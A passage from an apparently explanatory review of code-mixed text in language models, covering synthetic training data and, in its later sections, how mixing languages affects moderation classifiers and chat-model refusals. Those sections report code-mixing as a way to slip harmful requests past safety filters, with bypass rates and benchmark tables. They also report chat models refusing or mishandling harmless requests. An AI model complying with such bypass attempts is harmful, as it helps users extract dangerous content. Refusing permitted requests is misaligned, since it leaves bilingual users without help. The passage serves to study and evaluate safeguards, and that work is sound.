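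All four versions of mBERT also learned each task from natural mixed examples, which may have left little to learn from the extra text. CAT is meant for cases where no such examples exist, and synthetic text might help more there.

Santy and colleagues also plotted the vectors of Spanish–English sentences that had the same meaning but different amounts of mixing. After mBERT had trained on Hindi–English mixtures, versions of the same sentence lay closer together. Tan and Joty took a similar change in their own plots as a sign that CAT makes representations less dependent on language. But in Santy and colleagues' experiments, training on mixed text hardly improved the scores, so a model can represent different mixtures more similarly without becoming much more accurate on natural ones.

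#### Millions of synthetic sentences

Khanuja and colleagues had earlier achieved larger gains with more text. They trained mBERT on 2 million synthetic Hindi–English sentences or 8 million synthetic Spanish–English ones, and then on 93,000 real ones. The modified mBERT beat the original on nine of the 11 datasets, with an average gain of 0.9 points. The largest gains were about three points, for sentiment in Spanish–English and for finding names in Hindi–English.

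The real sentences came last in the training, so these results alone don't show how much the synthetic ones contributed. But Santy and colleagues used about the same number of real sentences with the same model and tasks, and saw almost no improvement. This suggests that the millions of synthetic sentences helped, although the two teams' training methods also differed.

The modified model did worse in two cases, and Khanuja and colleagues describe the difference as small in both. That is true for part-of-speech tagging, but in question answering the score fell from 71.96 to 68.01, the largest change in either direction. With 63 test questions, the fall could easily be due to chance. On inference, the modified model reached 63.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

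These tests are also easier than real use in one respect, because Khanuja and colleagues generally converted Hindi written in Latin letters to Devanagari before giving it to the models. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether synthetic training helps with the Latin spelling that people actually use.

### Synthetic examples for sentiment analysis

Zeng compared natural and synthetic examples as labelled training data. The natural data was about 12,200 Spanish–English tweets and 3,500 Malayalam–English comments on YouTube film reviews. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic examples after seeing 15 to 50 natural ones. A second method translated random parts of English tweets into Spanish. The table gives F1 scores on natural test posts for XLM-T, a version of XLM-R trained further on tweets.

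| Training data | Spanish–English | Malayalam–English |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.588 | 0.843 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| Natural and GPT-4 | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Random translation | 0.491 | not tested |
| Natural and random translation | 0.563 | not tested |

Natural examples were better than synthetic ones in both language pairs, although there were several times as many synthetic ones. Adding GPT-4's examples to the natural ones raised the Spanish–English score by 1.5 points but lowered the Malayalam–English score by 8 points.

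Synthetic examples helped more when natural ones were scarce. XLM-T scored 0.547 when trained on 3,000 natural tweets, and adding 50,000 synthetic ones raised this to 0.598, slightly better than training on all 12,200 natural tweets. Zeng estimates that the synthetic tweets cost about $38 and that labelling the other 9,000 or so natural ones would cost about $1,500. This is a strong argument for synthetic data when a developer has few examples in a language pair that GPT-4 handles well.

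Zeng attributes the loss in Malayalam–English to the type of mixing. The natural comments were mostly in Malayalam with some English words, while GPT-4 tended to write mostly in English with some Malayalam words. The annotator who compared the two rated GPT-4's sentences as natural slightly more often than the real ones. If Zeng is right, a model can learn the wrong pattern of mixing even from synthetic text that sounds natural.

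However, the training also differed between the languages. For Spanish–English, Zeng reduced the number of synthetic examples over five stages until only natural ones remained. The Malayalam–English model trained on everything in one stage, which had worked better in preliminary tests. The lack of a final stage on natural comments alone may account for part of the loss.

Random translation is the method most like CAT's, and adding its output to natural data lowered the score from 0.588 to 0.563, a loss of about 4%. Zeng gives the loss as 16.5%, but mistakenly uses the score of the model trained on random translations alone. Some of the loss may come from the source tweets, since the translated ones averaged 23 words and the natural ones 13. Still, randomly mixed training data evidently doesn't always help with natural text, even on a simple classification task.

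### Speech recognition and translation

The value of realistic mixing also depends on the task. Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025), in *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, compared several ways of generating mixed Arabic–English text, testing them on natural recordings of Egyptian speakers. The simplest replaced a random 19% of the Arabic words with their aligned English counterparts. Others followed linguistic theories, or used models trained on real mixed sentences to predict which words to switch or to translate English into mixed text.

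For speech recognition, the synthetic sentences were used to train a language model that helps choose the most likely words. A recogniser trained without any mixed speech got 64.5% of words wrong on mixed sentences, and adding sentences made by random replacement reduced this to 61.7%. Adding only about 3,300 natural recordings and their transcripts instead reduced it to 34.4%, although the comparison is unequal because the natural data included sound as well as text.

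With the natural recordings included, random replacement lowered the error rate further, to 32.5%. The best method, a model that translated English into mixed text, reached 32.4%, which is not significantly lower.

The benefit for speech probably comes from vocabulary. The methods that left less than 4% of the test words unknown to the system had error rates of 32.4% to 32.9%, while the others had 33.0% or 33.1%. A random mixture can supply a missing English word as well as a natural mixture can.

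In earlier experiments on translation, the same researchers found that random replacement gave no significant improvement once the training data included natural mixed sentences. Methods that had learned from real mixing improved translations by 0.7 and 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The share of sentences that annotators found natural correlated strongly with translation quality (0.92 and 0.97 in two settings) but not significantly with speech recognition results. Mazumder and Anil write that no study has related the quality of synthetic text to its benefit under controlled conditions. Hamed and colleagues come close, but most of their comparisons use different amounts of text for each method.

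CAT is probably closer to random replacement than to the methods that learn from real mixing. It could help a classifier handle unfamiliar words, but it has no information about where people switch languages.

Developers can also adapt a model to mixed text and then merge its parameters with those of the original model. *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025) tested this on Hindi–English and Spanish–English sentiment and hate-speech datasets. Merging matched or outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, particularly after further pretraining. The experiments involved no attacks, so they don't show whether merged models are harder to fool.

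Unmixed examples may already provide much of the benefit. Mazumder and Anil cite a hate-speech classifier that reached an F1 score of 0.60 on mixed posts after training only on separate Hindi and English examples, and 0.63 after mixed examples were added. Similarly, whole-sentence translations accounted for about 60% of CAT's gain against attacks with one or two embedded languages.

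## Code-mixed input to moderation classifiers and chat models

Companies often screen the messages people send to a chat model with a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels each message safe or unsafe. Most chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests. Code-mixing can flip the output of either system. The classifier may pass a harmful message it would have caught in English, or the chat model may answer a harmful request it would have refused in English. Either system may also block a harmless message, which matters just as much to the person who wrote it.

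None of the mixed-text tests described here involved searching for the language switches that most mislead a model, so their results are closer to those for random mixing than to those for Tan and Joty's attacks.

### A classifier trained on seventeen languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open language models to moderate text in 17 languages. They used 1.91 million examples, each with a user's message and a chat model's response. About 1.47 million came from machine-translating WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations from public chat logs. They did not deliberately include code-mixed text, although some of the real conversations may contain it.

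The translations kept the labels of their English originals. When annotators judged a small sample in both versions, the majority labels nearly always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Translation therefore seems to have preserved the labels well. Individual annotators often disagreed with each other about what counts as harmful, with an agreement score of 0.46.

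The scores below are F1 for the unsafe class, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe and $R$ is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. The first three columns use harmful requests from a collection called MultiJail, including a version by other researchers that mixes about ten languages. The last three use a general safety dataset called Aegis.

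| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, translated | MultiJail, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 94.10 | 86.44 | 88.55 | 87.85 | 83.00 | 85.13 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.39 | 73.59 | 84.13 | 84.71 | 72.89 | 80.32 |
| DuoGuard | 89.18 | 41.84 | 52.82 | 83.37 | 59.10 | 73.49 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.66 | 78.14 | 79.83 | 67.39 | 62.15 | 66.86 |
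| Google's moderation service | 83.14 | 80.85 | 82.19 | 74.54 | 73.60 | 72.89 |
| Perspective API | 53.79 | 45.37 | 32.52 | 31.15 | 26.11 | 27.26 |

(The paper prints two of DuoGuard's scores in the wrong columns, which the table corrects.)

Kumar and colleagues conclude that every classifier does worse on mixed text than on English, which is nearly right, although Llama Guard 3 did equally well on both in MultiJail. On each dataset, ten of the eleven classifiers they tested scored lower on the fully translated version than on the mixed one. In the question-answering tests, models also did better when more of the text was in English.

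Training on many languages without mixing them therefore seems to carry over to mixed input. The larger PolyGuard model scored 5.6 points lower with mixing on MultiJail and 2.7 lower on Aegis, but on both it did better on mixed text than on translations, which are closer to its training data. The paper also credits the real conversations with making the classifier more robust to code-mixing, but this remains a guess because its comparison of training sets includes no results on mixed text.

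### English plus one other language

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) mixed English with one other language at a time because they considered this more realistic than mixing ten. Their classifier writes a short explanation before giving a verdict. They trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages, then used reinforcement learning that gradually introduced more slang and local references.

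All the requests in this test are harmful, so every flag is correct and precision is $P = 1$. Recall, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches, is then $R = F_1/(2-F_1)$. The last two columns below use this formula to estimate the percentage that each classifier missed. The mixed scores are averages over several languages.

| Classifier | F1, English | F1, mixed | Missed, English | Missed, mixed |
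|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.22 | 96.68 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.35 | 92.95 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.68 | 77.12 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| WildGuard | 95.17 | 81.83 | 9.2 | 30.8 |
| DuoGuard | 90.62 | 71.22 | 17.2 | 44.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.69 | 45.59 | 23.5 | 70.5 |

MrGuard's F1 drops the least, by 1.54 points. But the number of harmful requests it misses nearly doubles, which is hard to see from the F1 scores.

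The comparison with WildGuard supports the idea that translated training data helps. WildGuard was trained on an English dataset, which Kumar and colleagues translated to train PolyGuard. WildGuard lost 13 points when one other language was mixed in, whereas the larger PolyGuard model lost fewer than 6 when about ten were mixed in. The two classifiers have different base models, so translation may not explain the whole difference.

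Other results suggest that multilingual training is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. GuardReasoner, trained only on English, lost 2.4 points. DuoGuard's training data included 100,000 examples in other languages, yet it lost 19 points, perhaps because it is a very small model. GuardReasoner and MrGuard both write out their reasoning, and Yang and colleagues think this makes them robust.

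The best evidence for that view is Aegis 2.0, which started from the same Llama model as MrGuard and used the same English examples, but gives no explanations and lost 41 points. However, MrGuard also used multilingual examples and reinforcement learning. The paper's ablation experiments don't include mixed text, so they can't separate these effects.

Because the test contains no safe requests, a classifier that flagged every message would get a perfect score. The results don't measure how often MrGuard would block harmless code-mixed text.

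### Prompts written by people

For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues collected more than 20,000 prompts for image generators from people at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India. About a fifth of the prompts switch languages within a sentence. The participants chose their own words and languages, so the text is closer to natural code-mixing than a program's output. But they were trying to get harmful images from harmless-sounding prompts, which most users of image generators don't do.

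The researchers ran two classifiers on the mixed prompts, then translated the non-English parts into English and ran the classifiers again. ShieldGemma is designed to detect harmful requests, and Perspective API is designed to detect toxic language. The table shows the percentage of prompts with each combination of verdicts.

| Mixed prompt | English version | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
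| Safe | Safe | 92.97 | 74.10 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 2.13 | 5.27 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.57 | 4.97 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.33 | 15.66 |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the second row. ShieldGemma flagged only 5.46% of the English versions, so its figure of 2.13% means that 39% of the prompts it flagged in English got past it when code-mixed. For Perspective API, the share was 25%. They conclude that code-mixing can get prompts past safety filters.

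The third row weakens that conclusion, because almost as many prompts flipped the other way. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the mixed prompts and 5.46% of the English ones, while Perspective API flagged 20.63% and 20.93%. If the test covered all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts, ShieldGemma passed about 88 that it would have flagged in English and flagged about 65 that it would have passed. Chance could plausibly explain that difference, and could easily explain the smaller one for Perspective API.

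Many of these flips may be due to instability, since a prompt whose score is close to the threshold can cross it after any small edit, including a clumsy machine translation. Rewording the English versions slightly and counting the flips would show how much of the effect comes from the change of language. Nobody labelled the prompts for this test, so the correct verdicts are also unknown.

The effect is much smaller on prompts that people wrote than in the synthetic tests. Perspective API's F1 fell by 21 points on the ten-language version of MultiJail and by 4 points on Aegis, but the share of human-written prompts it flagged fell by only 0.3 points. F1 and the share flagged aren't equivalent measures, and most of the human-written prompts contain little for a text classifier to detect. Still, a test that mixes ten languages is a poor guide to how often this classifier would miss harmful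 content in ordinary code-mixed text.

### Comprehension and safety in chat models

Earlier work suggested that code-mixing was a fairly reliable way to bypass a chat model's refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Song and colleagues in which mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 40% of the time. Results for newer models are less clear, partly because a model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it misunderstood the question.

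In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They tested models on 343 harmful requests set in African contexts. The requests were in English, in African languages, and in mixtures of English and an African language that bilingual speakers had checked. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and off-target answers, which neither refuse nor do what the user asked. The table gives percentages averaged over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

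| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African language | Harmful, mixed | Off-target, English | Off-target, African language | Off-target, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 4.4 | 25.5 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.1 |

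Mixing in English reduced off-target answers in all five models, presumably because they understood more of the request. Harmful answers became slightly less common in four models and slightly more common in DeepSeek. None of the five was much more likely to give a harmful answer to a mixed request than to an English one. Requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused had already been removed, so the rates are higher than they would be for a typical set of harmful requests.

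A simple equation shows why the harmful share is hard to interpret by itself. If $J$ is the share of harmful answers, $D$ the share of off-target ones and $h$ the share of the remaining responses that are harmful, then

$$J = (1-D)\,h$$

A model can therefore give more harmful answers because it refuses less often (higher $h$) or because it understands more requests (lower $D$). For DeepSeek, $J$ rose from 18.5% to 19.2% with mixing, but $h$ fell from about 25% to 23%. DeepSeek refused a larger share of the requests it engaged with when they were mixed, as did the other four models in the table.

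This calculation assumes that off-target answers come from misunderstanding, but some don't. GPT-4.1 was also told to count incomplete and evasive responses as off-target. Gemini 3.1 Pro went off target on 22% of all the benchmark's harmful requests in English, a language it understands.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the main exception to the pattern. Mixing lowered its off-target share from 60% to 9%, while harmful answers rose from 3% to 27% and refusals from 37% to 64%. Better comprehension alone should have brought its rate of harmful answers closer to the English rate, which was 2% across the whole benchmark. Mixing may have made its safety training less effective, or its off-target answers may have had a cause other than poor comprehension.

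Akinode and colleagues write that mixing reliably reduces off-target answers, but in their full results the share of these answers rose by more than 20 points for two of the twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 27B. Gemma 4's average for harmful answers is also doubtful. None of its answers to mixed Swahili requests were harmful, compared with 19% to 26% in the other five languages. Excluding Swahili changes the effect of mixing on its harmful share from a 1-point fall to a rise of about 3 points.

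Small differences in these results mean little. When native speakers labelled a sample of responses to requests in African languages, GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority label only 65% of the time, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. The paper does not report this check for code-mixed requests.

A chat model that misreads a harmful code-mixed request usually gives a useless answer, which does no harm. A moderation classifier that misreads the same request may label it safe and pass it to a chat model that understands it. A developer who tests only the chat model could therefore underestimate the risk of protecting it with a weaker classifier.

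### False alarms on ordinary mixed text

For people who mix languages every day, a classifier's most common error may be a false alarm. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that code-switching is a normal way to communicate in many African communities, not a form of attack. A classifier that treats it as suspicious would single out bilingual users for writing as they usually do.

Because harmful messages are rare, even a low false-alarm rate affects many harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 90 of them along with 1% of the rest, which is 999 harmless messages. If code-mixing raises the false-alarm rate to 2%, the classifier blocks 1,998 harmless messages. Raising the share of harmful messages it catches from 90% to 95% would stop only five more.

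The prompts collected by Rastogi and colleagues suggest that code-mixing causes false alarms. In one example, a classifier flagged a seemingly harmless request that used the Hausa word for "rope" but passed it when the word was in English. ShieldGemma would have passed 32% of the mixed prompts it flagged if they had been in English, and Perspective API would have passed 24%. Without human labels, these disagreements can't be confirmed as false alarms.

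One possible defence is to check both the original message and an English translation, and block the message if either looks unsafe. On these prompts, that would raise the share ShieldGemma blocks from 4.90% to 7.03%, and the share Perspective API blocks from 20.63% to 25.90%. Blocking only when both versions look unsafe would lower the shares to 3.33% and 15.66%, but would let through any harmful prompt that the classifier recognises in only one version. The right choice depends on how many of the prompts flagged in only one version are harmful, which nobody has measured.

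Chat models can also fail people who ask harmless questions. Akinode and colleagues tested models on 100 harmless requests worded much like harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 38% of them in English and an average of 30% in the six African languages. The drop came from off-target responses, which rose from 16% in English to 28% in the African languages, while refusals fell slightly from 46% to 42%. The study had no code-mixed version of these requests, so it is unclear whether adding English would have helped.

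Training on mixed text could reduce false alarms, but only if the training data includes harmless mixed examples. A classifier that sees mixed text only in harmful requests can learn to treat mixing as a sign of harm. CAT avoids this because it mixes sentences with every label. LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore, was trained on text in Singlish, the local variety of English, which often includes words from other languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding crudely translated training data made it worse.
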